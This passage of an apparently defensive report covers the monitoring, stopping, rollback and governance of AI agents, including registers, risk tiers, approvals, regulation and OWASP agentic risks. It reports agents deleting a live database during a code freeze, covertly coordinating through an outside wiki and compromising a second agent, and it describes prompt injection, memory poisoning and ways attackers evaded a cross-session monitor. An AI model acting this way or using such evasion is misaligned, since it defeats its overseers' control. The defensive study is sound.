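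Some monitors review a session only after it ends, too late to prevent harm during that session. SecurityBrief New Zealand describes one that OpenAI uses on its internal coding agents, in which GPT-5.4 Thinking reviews each interaction within 30 minutes of its end and sends suspicious cases to people. Such a review can uncover a pattern of misbehaviour and prevent a repeat.

### Ways to stop an agent

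Throttling, which limits how many actions an agent can take in a given time, is the mildest response. It suits an alarm that may be false, because the agent can keep working, but it offers little protection when a single action can cause the harm, such as emailing out a customer database.

Revoking an agent's credentials cuts off its access to other systems but leaves its model running. How quickly this works depends on the systems that receive the credentials. Some check each token with a central server and refuse a revoked one at once. Others check only the token's signature and expiry time, so they accept a revoked token until it expires. If a token has 15 minutes left, an agent taking two actions a second can still take 1,800 more. The company must also block requests for new tokens and revoke the credentials of any helper agents.

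Pausing an agent keeps its prompt and unfinished work, which helps both the investigation and a later restart. Ending the agent is more certain, but it can leave work half done and other processes running, such as a background script, a scheduled job or a helper agent on another machine. A kill switch that ends only the main loop will miss these processes. A better one cuts the network connection, credentials and computing power from outside the runtime, so it works even if the agent has taken over its own machine. Who may use the switch is a governance question.

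### Which harms can be undone

Once the agent has stopped, the company can try to roll back the agent's actions. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's context from the outside world. The runtime can always restore the context by cutting the prompt back to an earlier point, but it can restore the outside world only after some actions. Some actions change nothing, some can be exactly reversed by an opposite action, and some have no practical remedy.

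Restoring an agent's context without its working environment, or the reverse, causes new errors. If the runtime removes the record of an order for paper from the prompt but doesn't cancel the order, the agent may place it again. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores both together from a saved checkpoint and keeps notes on the failed attempt for the agent to use on the next one. *TrajAD* (2026) describes a shorter rollback, in which a monitor halts the agent after a faulty step, returns it to the step before and lets it try again. Both methods suit work inside a sandbox, where the runtime controls everything the agent can change.

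Outside the sandbox, a remedy often depends on other people:

| Harm | Possible remedy | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted or altered file | Restore a copy saved beforehand | Loss of changes that other people have made since |
| Wrong figure in a database | Reverse the change | Decisions that people based on the wrong figure |
| Mistaken order | Cancel it before dispatch | Fees, or goods already on their way |
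| Payment to a fraudster | Ask the bank to recall it | Money that the recipient has already moved |
| Stolen password | Replace it | Anything the thief did in the meantime |
| Customer data sent to an outsider | Ask the recipient to delete it | Copies, and what the recipient has read |

*Parallax* (2026) proposes that before an agent takes any destructive action, the system should save enough information to reverse it. The paper acknowledges that this may not work for sent emails, published messages or requests to other companies' services, and recommends human approval for such irreversible actions.

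Applying such a policy requires knowing which tools are reversible. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, drafted ratings for 536 tools from 20 MCP servers on a five-level scale. Of the 481 tools that came with comparable labels, 118 had labels that disagreed with the draft ratings. The draft ratings are themselves uncertain, since a reviewer working with AI approved ratings for 148 tools and only 75 of these matched the draft. In experiments on files, databases and web browsers, Waghmare and Sufi also found that recovery depended on what the software had saved beforehand and what had changed since, so a tool's label cannot establish in advance whether recovery will be possible.

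Memory makes the problem last longer. If an agent saves a false supplier address in March and uses it until June, correcting the memory does not correct three months of orders. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, identifies rollback as the rarest capability among the systems it covers. Most of them do not record which decisions relied on which memory, so whoever finds a false entry has no definite list of actions to repair.

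### Harm spread across many sessions

All the monitors described so far follow one agent or one run at a time. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) criticises MI9 for targeting individual agents and not connecting its checks at each step to the total risk across an organisation. An attacker can exploit this gap by splitting up the attack. In an example from *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026), someone controls 20 accounts and makes five attempts from each, spread over different agents. Each agent's dashboard shows a violation rate of about 1%, which looks like background noise, so nobody notices the campaign of 100 attempts.

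Attackers have already used this method. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, cite a campaign against 30 targets in which the attackers divided their work into small, innocent-looking tasks for Claude Code. Anthropic discovered the campaign by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

The team built its own version of such an attack, in which one model plans a cyber attack and gives harmless-sounding pieces of it to other agents in separate accounts. A standard monitor caught it a fifth as often as it caught earlier attacks. The team's improved monitor gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from all users. When a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model reads the relevant conversations together. About 99% of traffic passes with almost no added delay.

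With 10 harmless conversations for each harmful one, this monitor caught 81% to 87% of attack campaigns and refused something in 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. The standard monitor caught 75% at a similar false-positive rate. At a ratio of 100 to one, the new monitor caught 66% and the standard one 55%, both with a false-positive rate of about 1.5%. Attacks are probably much rarer still in real traffic, so false alarms would outnumber real ones, as they can in reviews of single actions. Brown and colleagues also found that attackers could delay detection by renaming files or changing their vocabulary, so that related requests landed in different groups. The researchers revised the monitor to compare each request with several groups.

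*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) keeps a running list of what each user has obtained. An expert first breaks an attack into its parts, such as the fake login page and the deceptive email needed for phishing. After every session, a model checks the agent's output for these parts and adds any it finds to the user's list. The system raises an alarm when the list contains enough parts of one attack. Repeated or harmless sessions add nothing, so an attacker cannot hide the evidence among ordinary requests. On 336 test scenarios, Magnet had a recall of 75.0%, against 44.6% for a monitor that judged each session separately. It covers only attacks that an expert has already broken down, and Isak and Dressman assumed the attacker would use a single account.

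Both systems need to retain and compare material from many users' sessions, which increases the privacy risk that logs already carry.

Agents can also act together without an attacker. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a large number of OpenAI's agents used an outside website as a message board. *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on the site, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. A single wiki post might not look alarming in one agent's log. Counting the agents that wrote to the same unfamiliar site could have revealed the pattern, and a default-deny network policy that did not list the site would have blocked the posts.

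## Ownership, approval and accountability

A company needs to know which agents it has to notice that many of them are writing to the same unfamiliar website. Teams often set up agents for their own purposes, and IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from Singapore's digital regulator, warns of "agent sprawl", in which agents multiply without central management. The usual remedy is a register that lists every agent and who is accountable for it.

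### The register

IMDA recommends that one central system issue and track all agents' identities and permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend denying access to any agent or key missing from the register, and regularly comparing the register with the agents actually running. This comparison can uncover unregistered agents, or unused agents whose credentials still work.

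An entry for the office-supplies agent might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Order stationery from approved suppliers |
| Owner | Head of purchasing, or the deputy |
| Risk tier | 3, the highest |
| Approved tools | Catalogue search, ordering and email, at reviewed versions |
| Limits | 20 boxes per order; a person approves anything over $500 |
| Rule changes | The owner makes them after a security engineer has checked them |
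| Exceptions | 60 boxes per order until 15 January, for an office move |
| Authority to stop | The owner, the deputy or the security engineer on call |
| Retirement | Review on 30 June; if nobody needs the agent, revoke its credentials and keep its logs |

A named owner matters most when several agents share a task. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a faulty payment that results from a chain of decisions by planning, retrieval and execution agents, each of which keeps only a partial log. Investigators may never find out which decision caused the error, but the company still needs someone to repair the damage and change the system.

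According to IMDA, PwC Singapore divides responsibility for an agent system that drafts reports among four parties. The use-case owner is accountable for whether the system suits its purpose, a risk team advises on controls, the developers maintain and monitor it, and users check each draft before relying on it. An agent that places orders has no reader to catch its mistakes, so preventing them depends more on the limits its owner sets.

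Changing an agent's order limit from 20 boxes to 2,000 can do more harm than any single order. The six agencies say that agents should never be able to modify their own privileges. IMDA advises companies to decide in advance which changes require a review, because altering one agent can disrupt others that depend on it. A new version of the underlying model should also require a review, since it can change the agent's behaviour even when the written rules stay the same.

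Exceptions need an end date so that, for example, the 60-box limit doesn't stay in force after the office move. Someone who is always available should have the authority to stop an agent, because it can take thousands of actions while staff look for its owner. The engineer on call might be allowed to pause the agent, with only the owner able to restart it. The entry for an agent such as the bank's trading agent should also explain how to stop it without leaving a series of trades half finished.

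### Scoring an agent's risk

A company with hundreds of agents can't examine them all equally closely, so it needs a way to assign risk tiers. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) provides a scoring method for agents that companies build themselves.

The assessor records what the system is and where it operates, then checks whether it counts as an agent by looking for six properties, such as having a goal and being able to act. These properties don't affect its tier. The assessor then chooses one of five autonomy levels, from a user who directs every action to one who can only observe, and scores 12 dimensions of risk from 1 to 3. A final checklist covers matters such as personal data and credit decisions. The answers affect the recommended controls but not the tier.

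The office-supplies agent could score as follows:

| Dimension | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 2 | Acts alone, but staff can intervene |
| Decision scope | 1 | Decides only what to order |
| Temporal coupling | 2 | Each step depends on earlier ones |
| Action authority | 3 | Places orders that commit money |
| System reach | 3 | Uses suppliers' systems |
| Blast radius | 2 | Can disrupt a department's budget |
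| Persistence | 2 | Remembers the current session |
| Reversibility | 2 | Can cancel some orders before dispatch |
| Control authority | 1 | Directs no other agents |
| Data sensitivity | 2 | Reads confidential price lists |
| Aggregation risk | 1 | Doesn't combine data across sessions |
| Data egress paths | 3 | Can email people outside the company |

The total is 24 and the average is 2.0, but the agent is in Tier 3 because it has three scores of 3. A single 3 would be enough, as would the highest autonomy level. Otherwise, an agent whose highest score is 2 is in Tier 2, and one that scores 1 throughout is in Tier 1. Under Liu and colleagues' rules, a single 2 rules out Tier 1 whatever the average is, so the average can never help to separate Tier 1 from Tier 2, although they say it does.

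Tier 1 controls include documentation, basic human oversight and audit logs. Tier 2 adds limits on the model's behaviour, a kill switch and closer monitoring. Tier 3 adds validation by an outside party, continuous monitoring and reports to regulators, and the agent may need the board's approval before launch.

This is a lot of scrutiny for an agent that buys paper, but the company could reduce it by limiting what the agent does. The agent could draft orders for a clerk to place, search a stored copy of the catalogue, and contact suppliers only through a form with fixed fields. Each change would lower one of the 3s to a 2 or less, and together they would move the agent to Tier 2. A lower spending limit would not change the tier, because ARC, like MI9's risk index, takes little account of spending limits.

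Liu and colleagues scored seven typical kinds of agent as illustrations. None were in Tier 1 and four were in Tier 3, including an advisory tool that takes no action but reads regulated data. Their transaction agent, which makes purchases and payments, was in Tier 2 because they gave it 1 for action authority, the score for agents that only read or advise. Under their own scoring guide, full authority over transactions scores 3, which would put the agent in Tier 3. They acknowledge that scoring is subjective, and a mistake like this is a good reason to have a second person check the scores.

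They also expect critics to call the method too restrictive, and reply that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one. This is a sound reason not to average the risks. But if most useful agents end up in Tier 3, the tier does little to help a company decide which to examine first.

### Which actions a person approves

Dayos, an automation company in IMDA's case studies, assigns tiers to actions instead of whole agents. It rated each type of IT request by how much harm a mistake could do, whether staff could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, with only the user's confirmation, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem, but an engineer must approve the fix. Dayos bars the agent from handling the remaining 10%, which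 include security changes.

Dayos reasons that mistakes in the first group cause no lasting damage because staff can reverse every action. That seems too optimistic for password resets. If an impostor requests one, the impostor is also the person who confirms it, and a second reset won't undo the exposure of whatever they have read by then.

IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and would let users require it in other cases, such as purchases above a certain price. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. They would also hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. For actions with moderate stakes, they suggest approval by several agents, with a person added when the stakes are high. Using several agents offers little extra protection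 if they all run on the same model.

Reviewing every step leaves less time for the high-impact ones, so it may not be safer than reviewing those alone. Suppose a manager has 30 minutes a day to review an agent that takes 200 actions, 10 of them high-impact. Reviewing everything leaves nine seconds per action, while reviewing only the high-impact ones leaves three minutes for each.

In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, those who had answered many approval requests were the least likely to refuse a dangerous command. Fatigue may explain part of this, although careless testers may also have clicked faster and so answered more requests. But testers overall let most of the dangerous commands through, so reducing the number of requests won't by itself make approval reliable. High-impact actions still need a fixed limit that holds when the approver makes a mistake.

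Selective review has its own gap, because someone has to define "high-impact" in advance. An agent could place five orders for $499 each without reaching a $500 threshold. A threshold on the day's total would close that gap, and an audit of randomly chosen low-impact actions could reveal others. The company also needs a rule for when nobody answers an approval request, and IMDA recommends denying the action in that case.

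### What the approver sees

IMDA advises companies to keep approval requests short and make the risk clear, without long logs or raw data. For the mistaken paper order, a useful request would be "1,200 boxes, $48,000, usual order 12 boxes". Ordinary code should take these figures directly from the tool call, because a hijacked agent could write a reassuring summary of a harmful order.

Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, explains complex commands in plain language. In one example, it tells the user that a command will make a compressed backup of a database and leave the original unchanged. This is accurate, but it omits a risk that an approver should consider. The command puts a second copy of all the data in another folder, where other people may be able to read it.

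CodeBuddy also limits how long some approvals last. Permission to edit files ends with the session, while permission to run a shell command can be permanent for a project. If a later command resembles an approved one but looks riskier, such as a download that now also writes a file, the software can prompt the user for approval again.

To detect rubber-stamping, IMDA suggests tracking how often approvers reject or change an action and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate could mean that the approver isn't paying attention or that the agent rarely makes mistakes. A company can find out which by occasionally inserting a dangerous request that it has secretly made harmless, as Anthropic did. Approvers also need to understand what they are approving. IMDA gives the example of people who have an agent write software but lack the expertise to judge the code.

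### Evidence for auditors

An auditor who arrives months later depends on records, and has to know whether anyone has altered them. In a tamper-evident log, each record includes a hash of the one before it. If eᵢ is the i-th event and H is the hash function, the record's hash is

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ).

If someone changes a March order from 1,200 boxes to 12, that record's hash no longer matches the one stored in the next record. An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate every later hash, so the company should regularly send the latest hash to an outsider, such as the auditor, whose copy the intruder can't change. Hashes can't reveal an action that the software never logged.

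An attestation is a signed statement about what a system did or which software it ran. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want agents to prove that they are running the expected, unmodified code. An enforcement point could similarly sign a statement that it checked a particular order against version 14 of the rules and allowed it.

According to IMDA, a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data-privacy company, combines these methods. Before each monthly run, the head of human resources signs a credential that specifies which employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total payment. Protected hardware holds the salaries and bank details, checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. The system records each step, including the blocked ones, in a log that outsiders can verify.

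An auditor could use this log to confirm that the total stayed under the maximum, but not that every salary was correct. A false expense claim below the limit would pass, and if the head of human resources signed the wrong maximum, the hardware would still enforce it.

Proof that a check ran doesn't show that the check was effective. Google's demonstration gateway, which searched for the text "149.00" to enforce a refund limit, could have produced a valid attestation while allowing a $10,000 refund. A signed human approval likewise proves only that somebody clicked the button. Attestations also cover only the actions that reached the check, so an auditor should compare them with records the agent can't influence, such as suppliers' invoices and bank statements. An invoice with no matching attestation would suggest that the agent had bypassed the check.

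Agents can now produce some of the evidence as well. Cyber Sierra, another of IMDA's case studies, built an agent system that answers security questionnaires. At one financial institution, it cut a task of more than 100 hours to 15 minutes. Early versions gave wrong answers when they relied on expired documents, so the company tagged documents with expiry dates and other data, which deterministic code uses to select current ones. Auditors still need to examine the controls that the answers describe.

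### Official guidance and standards

On 1 May 2026, the US civilian cyber security agency announced six-agency guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners (CISA, 2026). The agencies advise organisations to manage agents within their existing security programmes, introduce them gradually, and expand their access only as results justify it. They recommend a central policy check on every request, isolated environments that prevent agents from writing to the logs, and written policies that define who owns the risk and who is legally accountable. They also suggest that organisations consider whether a simpler tool could do the job, or whether the task is needed.

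The guidance is not legally binding. Its strictest recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It also recommends that organisations put resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency until security practices mature.

Singapore's framework is also advice, but more permissive. The government launched it in January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. Under the framework, organisations should limit risks in advance, keep people accountable, apply technical controls throughout an agent's life, and prepare users for their responsibilities. IMDA prefers fixed limits on tools to instructions in a prompt, and holds that the organisation deploying an agent remains accountable for it. The framework's case studies include the payroll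 agent, which would be hard to justify under the six agencies' advice because it handles sensitive data and moves money.

The US standards agency NIST is at an earlier stage. Its *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, published in February 2026, sets out plans to support industry standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. NIST promised guidelines but imposed no requirements. It also invited comments on its draft paper about agent identity and, according to the law firm Pillsbury, planned meetings with the finance, health care and education sectors.

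Liu and colleagues describe ISO/IEC 42001 as the first international standard for AI management systems. It is voluntary and covers how an organisation manages its use of AI, so a company could follow it and still give one agent too much access.

Two companies can make voluntary guidance binding between them by writing it into a contract. Someone must also translate the guidance into rules that software can enforce, which is possible for only some requirements.

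### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding law, but its main duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, and took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review. The main dates are now:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans on certain uses of AI |
| 2 August 2026 | Duties to tell people when they are dealing with AI |
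| 2 December 2026 | New bans covering AI-generated sexual images of children and of people who have not consented |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as employment, education and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products that already have EU safety rules |

SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations* (2026) covers the August 2026 duties. According to AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*, the Commission gives agents as an example of systems that must identify themselves, although an agent that communicates only with other machines is exempt. So the office-supplies agent would probably have to identify itself when it emails a salesperson, but not when it sends an order to the supplier's software.

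High-risk systems will need technical documentation and human oversight (Skadden, *AI Act Update*, 2026). In May 2026, the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. The guidelines are not strictly binding but will influence regulators. Under the draft, classification depends on a system's intended purpose, and several AI systems working together count as one, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. Keeping a person involved does not change the classification (Data Protection Report, *Is my use case a high-risk AI system*, 2026).

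"High risk" therefore means something different under the Act than in ARC. An agent that sifts job applications is high-risk under the Act even if a manager makes every final decision. The office-supplies agent is in ARC's highest tier, but the Act's high-risk duties would not apply to it, however much it could spend, because ordering paper is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. A company that relied only on the legal category would miss the risks that come from an agent's access.

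The amended law exempts many high-risk systems already in use when the duties begin, unless their designs later change significantly. A company's record of changes could therefore determine whether the law applies to an agent. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their designs don't change.

The law still has few provisions specific to agents. The July amendment to the European Union's AI Act lists agentic AI under "other emerging AI technologies" in its codes for the bodies that will assess high-risk systems. The European Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary in *How are AI agents addressed within AI Act*. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. It concludes that a provider's first task is to list all the agent's external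 actions, including its data flows and the systems it connects to. A good register would already contain much of this information.

### Agents that deal with other organisations

A company's register and kill switch cover only its own agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings by how much governance the agents share.

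In the simplest case, one organisation governs every agent. If its office-supplies agent sends a bad order to its payments agent, the organisation can pause both, read both logs and change the rules for either.

In the second setting, several organisations use a shared environment, such as an online marketplace, under agreed rules. The company can stop its own agent but not the supplier's, and the supplier may profit if its agent persuades the company's agent to order more. Only the marketplace operator can suspend both agents, so the rules need to establish who may authorise a suspension, what logs each side must keep and how to settle a disputed order.

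Some harms are hard for any one company to detect. IMDA warns that pricing agents from different companies might observe one another and settle on higher prices without being told to collude. Each company's log could look normal, but the marketplace operator would be better placed to notice the pattern.

The third setting is the open internet, where an agent may deal with unknown parties and no central authority governs them all. The gym booking was close to this, since Andrew had no authority over the gym's system. Reid and colleagues conclude that as agents move from the first setting to the third, controls depend more on shared agreements and public infrastructure that no single company governs.

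A company can still limit what it exposes. According to IMDA, the drug maker MSD by default confines agents built into outside software to that software, so they cannot act freely across MSD's other systems. IMDA recommends asking vendors for narrowly limited keys, a separate identity for each agent and logs of tool calls. If a vendor can't provide them, the company can withhold sensitive data or build its own alternative.

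Stability Solutions, a blockchain company, took stronger precautions with its first public-facing agent. The agent has its own set of data, and employees check messages from outsiders before the agent receives them. But the company's internal agents choose that data, so a mistake by one of them could give the public a way to obtain a trade secret. The company expects to drop the human check as the agent improves, but if prompt injection has no complete fix, the company will still need a firm limit on what the agent can disclose.

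## Which risks each layer can handle

Stability Solutions could protect its trade secrets by checking incoming messages, filtering the agent's replies, or keeping the secrets out of the agent's data. A company faces a similar choice of layer for every requirement it places on an agent. In April 2026, Koch, an independent researcher, published a method for making that choice.

### Turning a requirement into a control

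The method takes a requirement from a standard or a company policy and rewrites it as seven items:

κ = ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩

Here a is the actor, x the action, r the resource or outside effect, φ the condition, δ the decision (allow, deny, escalate, rewrite or only log), ε the evidence the control produces, and o the owner responsible for it.

Koch's main example is a purchasing agent that may send purchase orders only to approved vendors. The actor is the agent, the action is creating an order, the resource is the vendor's record, and the condition is that the vendor is on the approved list. The software allows or denies the order and signs a record of the decision. The purchasing department owns the rule. A person must also approve purchases above €5,000. For this rule, the condition is the order's total, the decision is to escalate, and the evidence is a log entry with the approval,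 the requester's identity and the time.

The company also wants its supplier rankings to be fair, explainable and open to challenge. It has no exact test of a fair ranking, so nobody can write the condition that a runtime rule would check. A missing condition is an early sign that a requirement does not suit a runtime rule.

Koch then applies six tests, based partly on Schneider's work on what a monitor can enforce. Koch gives only overall ratings, high for the €5,000 threshold and low for the rankings, so the answers to the individual tests below are illustrative.

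| Test | A runtime rule is suitable if | Approval above €5,000 | Fair supplier rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Prevention has to come before the action | Yes, the order commits money | Mostly no, bias shows over many rankings |
| Observability | The software has the facts beforehand | Yes, the total is in the tool call | Only partly |
| Determinacy | The rule is exact | Yes | No |
| Judgement | The decision needs little social or ethical judgement | Yes | No |
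| Reversibility | A mistake is hard to undo | Often | Less so, the company can revise a ranking |
| Evidence | A log can show what the control did | Yes | No, a log cannot prove fairness |

The enforcement point checks the approval threshold. Design, audits and human review address fair ranking. The vendor rule uses two layers. The company limits which vendors the agent can look up, and the runtime checks the vendor's identity before each order. Koch notes that this check is far easier to enforce if the agent starts with only purchasing tools and limited credentials.

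Koch has not tested this design method on working agents. Nobody has shown that two teams would score a requirement the same way, or that the scores lead to safer agents. The method also has no rule for mixed results. For example, a company might require that its agent's emails never mislead suppliers. The full text is available before the agent sends it, and nobody can unsend it, so this requirement passes on timing, observability and reversibility. It fails on determinacy and judgement. Koch sends unclear cases to a person by default, but a person cannot read every email. A second model can check the rest if the company can accept its errors.

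The tests can also sort only those requirements that somebody has thought to write down, and in the gym case nobody had.

### The OWASP list

Lists of known risks help a company find the requirements it has missed. OWASP (2025) developed its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* with more than 100 specialists. It published the list in December 2025 and was still presenting it as the current edition a year later. In September 2026, OWASP (2026) released a new edition of a separate list, which covers applications built on language models. Prompt injection remains first on that list despite a limited number of incidents (Coker, 2026). Excessive agency, which means giving a model more power than its job requires, rose from sixth to third (Constantin, 2026).

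The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) says both lists turned scattered research into categories that companies can test, but are hard to translate into controls. The lists are also incomplete. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* scored 16 security frameworks against its own set of 193 threats, compiled with the help of AI. OWASP's work on agents scored highest, with 65.3% coverage.

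The best public evidence on how these risks occur is *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 487 public reports of agent failures and demonstrated weaknesses. Kumar and colleagues matched 451 of these to the OWASP list. The average report fell under about two of the ten risks, so the categories overlap and one control can reduce several. Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells agent security products, warn that their counts reflect what people disclose and can't show how often agents fail. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't report whether a control worked. We therefore can't determine from the registry which layer handles which risk, and the assignments below rest mainly on how each control works.

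### Hijacked goals, misused tools and abused identities

The first risk in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) is goal hijack, in which an attacker's text redirects what the agent is trying to do. OWASP's example is EchoLeak. In June 2025, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send out data without the user clicking anything in it. Kumar and colleagues classify EchoLeak as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer.

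An evaluation-layer check can catch a hijack by flagging the hostile text when it arrives or by detecting that the agent's next action doesn't fit the user's request. It is likely to miss hostile text with new wording, and it may also miss a hijack whose result looks like ordinary work. For example, if text on a supplier's page leads the office-supplies agent to choose that supplier's more expensive paper, the order still goes to an approved vendor for the right product in the right quantity. The main protection is to limit what a hijacked agent can do, through narrow credentials, few tools and a default-deny network policy. In the paper example, a price cap would limit the loss.

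Tool misuse means that an agent uses a legitimate tool unsafely while staying within its permissions. The gym cancellation is one example. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* (2025) describes another, in which an attacker tricks an invoice agent into emailing sensitive documents to an outsider. A second model can help because it can compare the tool call with the user's request. It does worse when the harm builds up over many small calls. It also does worse when the user has left the limits of the task unclear, as tests of Claude Code's reviewer by Ji and colleagues showed.

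Sandboxes and identity checks do little against the misuse of permitted access, so defence depends on fixed rules for the arguments of a call, human approval, and narrower tools. According to Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications*, OWASP extends least privilege with a principle it calls "least agency", under which an agent should have only as much autonomy as it needs for safe, bounded tasks. The office-supplies agent, for example, could draft large orders but not place them on its own.

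Identity abuse is much harder for a second model to detect. Palo Alto Networks describes a customer-support agent that reuses an administrator's token, left over from an earlier job, to open restricted personnel files. The request may be identical to one the administrator would make, so a reviewer that reads only the conversation and the tool call cannot determine whose token the runtime attached or whether the token should still exist. The system that receives the request can detect the misuse if each agent has its own short-lived identity and the system checks it every time. Infrastructure should handle these checks, with a central register to find unused identities.

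### Hostile components, unexpected code and poisoned memory

A supply chain attack arrives in something the company installs or connects, such as a package, an MCP server or a skill (a bundle of instructions and scripts that teaches an agent a new task). *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (Gore, 2026) cites research in which 5.2% of the skills examined showed strong signs of malicious intent and 26.1% had at least one vulnerability.

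An evaluation-layer check can read a skill's instructions or a tool's description and flag a suspicious line. But a malicious package can run its own code as soon as the agent installs it, without making another tool call for the check to review. Before an agent installs anything, the company needs to decide what it allows, using an approved list, pinned versions and a scan of each new component. The list has to cover every agent in the company, because one team's vetting doesn't protect another team that installs the same package unchecked. This is therefore mainly a task for platform governance.

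For unexpected code execution, the evaluation layer checks the script or command before it runs. This can catch an obvious attempt to delete files, but disguised code is harder to detect, and so is a short script that downloads the harmful part later. This category also includes flaws in the software around the agent, which an attacker may exploit with data that does not look like code. The sandbox has to be the main defence because it limits what code can do, whether or not the code looks harmful.

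In one test, Gore asked a coding agent called Pi to install a malicious MCP server. Pi's software did not support MCP servers, so the agent searched the computer, found a copy of Claude Code and installed the server there, compromising a second agent. Gore had not expected this, and it is hard to imagine anyone writing a rule against it in advance. A sandbox that confined Pi to its own folders would have blocked the change without one.

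Memory poisoning corrupts stored information that an agent uses later. Screening text when the agent saves and retrieves it works best if the text contains an instruction. It works badly on a plausible falsehood such as "The supplier has moved its account to another bank", because nothing in the sentence shows whether it is true. The company has to control who can write to the agent's memory, record where each entry came from, and require confirmation from a trusted source before anyone relies on a change of bank details. Keeping a separate memory for each user limits how far a false entry can spread.

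*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) identifies a similar limit in a very different monitor, which relies on evidence from the operating system. The paper's tests cover 11 of 25 threat categories from two other OWASP lists and partly cover three more. Several missing categories involve things the monitor cannot observe, including the indexes from which agents retrieve documents, the systems that manage identities, and the people who interpret an agent's output.

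### Failures between agents, and between agents and people

Insecure communication between agents covers forged, altered, intercepted and repeated messages. Suppose the purchasing agent tells the payments agent to pay invoice 118, and an attacker records the message and sends it again. The two copies are identical, so a model cannot tell from the text which one to reject. A unique number on each message would expose the repeat, and a signature would expose a forged sender or an altered amount. An evaluation-layer check is more useful when the sender is genuine but hijacked, because its messages carry a valid signature and only the content is wrong. Peters-Gill and colleagues found with CaMeL that it is still safer if the receiving agent does not treat everything in another agent's message as a trusted instruction.

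In a cascading failure, a fault spreads from one agent, session or workflow to others. For example, a stock-keeping agent might misread a need for 12 boxes as 1,200. The purchasing agent then orders 1,200, and the payments agent pays the matching invoice. A reviewer assigned to the payments agent would find that all the documents match. Shared limits, such as a monthly budget for all three agents, can stop the error from growing. So can a circuit breaker, which cuts the connection between systems when errors or unusual activity pass a set level. Someone also needs the authority to pause all three agents at once, which only central management can provide.

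The ninth risk is that a confident but wrong or deceptive output persuades someone to take a harmful action, often by approving it. A second model can flag a claim that the agent's sources don't support, but it cannot determine what the reader already knows or will check. The approval screen may add to the problem. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* warns that "Update customer record" can stand for a direct change to a live database, and "Schedule follow-up emails" for five tool calls, one of which reads 50,000 customer records. It also describes attackers who exploit systems that automatically approve unanswered requests. They submit a dangerous request on a Friday with a two-hour time limit, and it takes effect before anyone returns on Monday.

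Better approval screens help, but the company should also set a limit that still applies when someone approves an action by mistake. If the database limits each export to 100 records, a manager who approves the follow-up emails cannot accidentally release 50,000.

The last risk is rogue agents, which act harmfully outside their intended role. Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite an incident from July 2025 in which a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, after people had repeatedly told it to make no changes. A reviewer might well have recognised the deletion as dangerous. The reviewer would be less reliable against an agent that hid its purpose behind harmless-looking steps, and it would not help with an agent that a team had never connected to it.

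Infrastructure would have protected the database more firmly in the Replit case, where the freeze was an instruction to the model. If the company had also withdrawn the agent's permission to change the database, the freeze would have held whatever the agent did. For unregistered agents, a company needs a central way to find them and a way to cut off their credentials from outside.

### The ten risks by layer

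| Risk | What an evaluation-layer check can catch | What it is likely to miss | What must carry the load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal hijack | Obvious injected instructions; actions unrelated to the request | New wordings; harmful actions that fit the task | Infrastructure: narrow credentials, few tools, restricted network |
| Tool misuse | Calls out of proportion to the request | Misuse under a vague request; harm spread over many calls | Fixed rules on arguments, human approval, narrower tools |
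| Identity abuse | Unusual requests for access | A valid token in the wrong hands | Infrastructure: separate, short-lived identities |
| Supply chain | Suspicious instructions in a skill or tool description | Code that runs on installation | Platform: approved list, pinned versions, scans |
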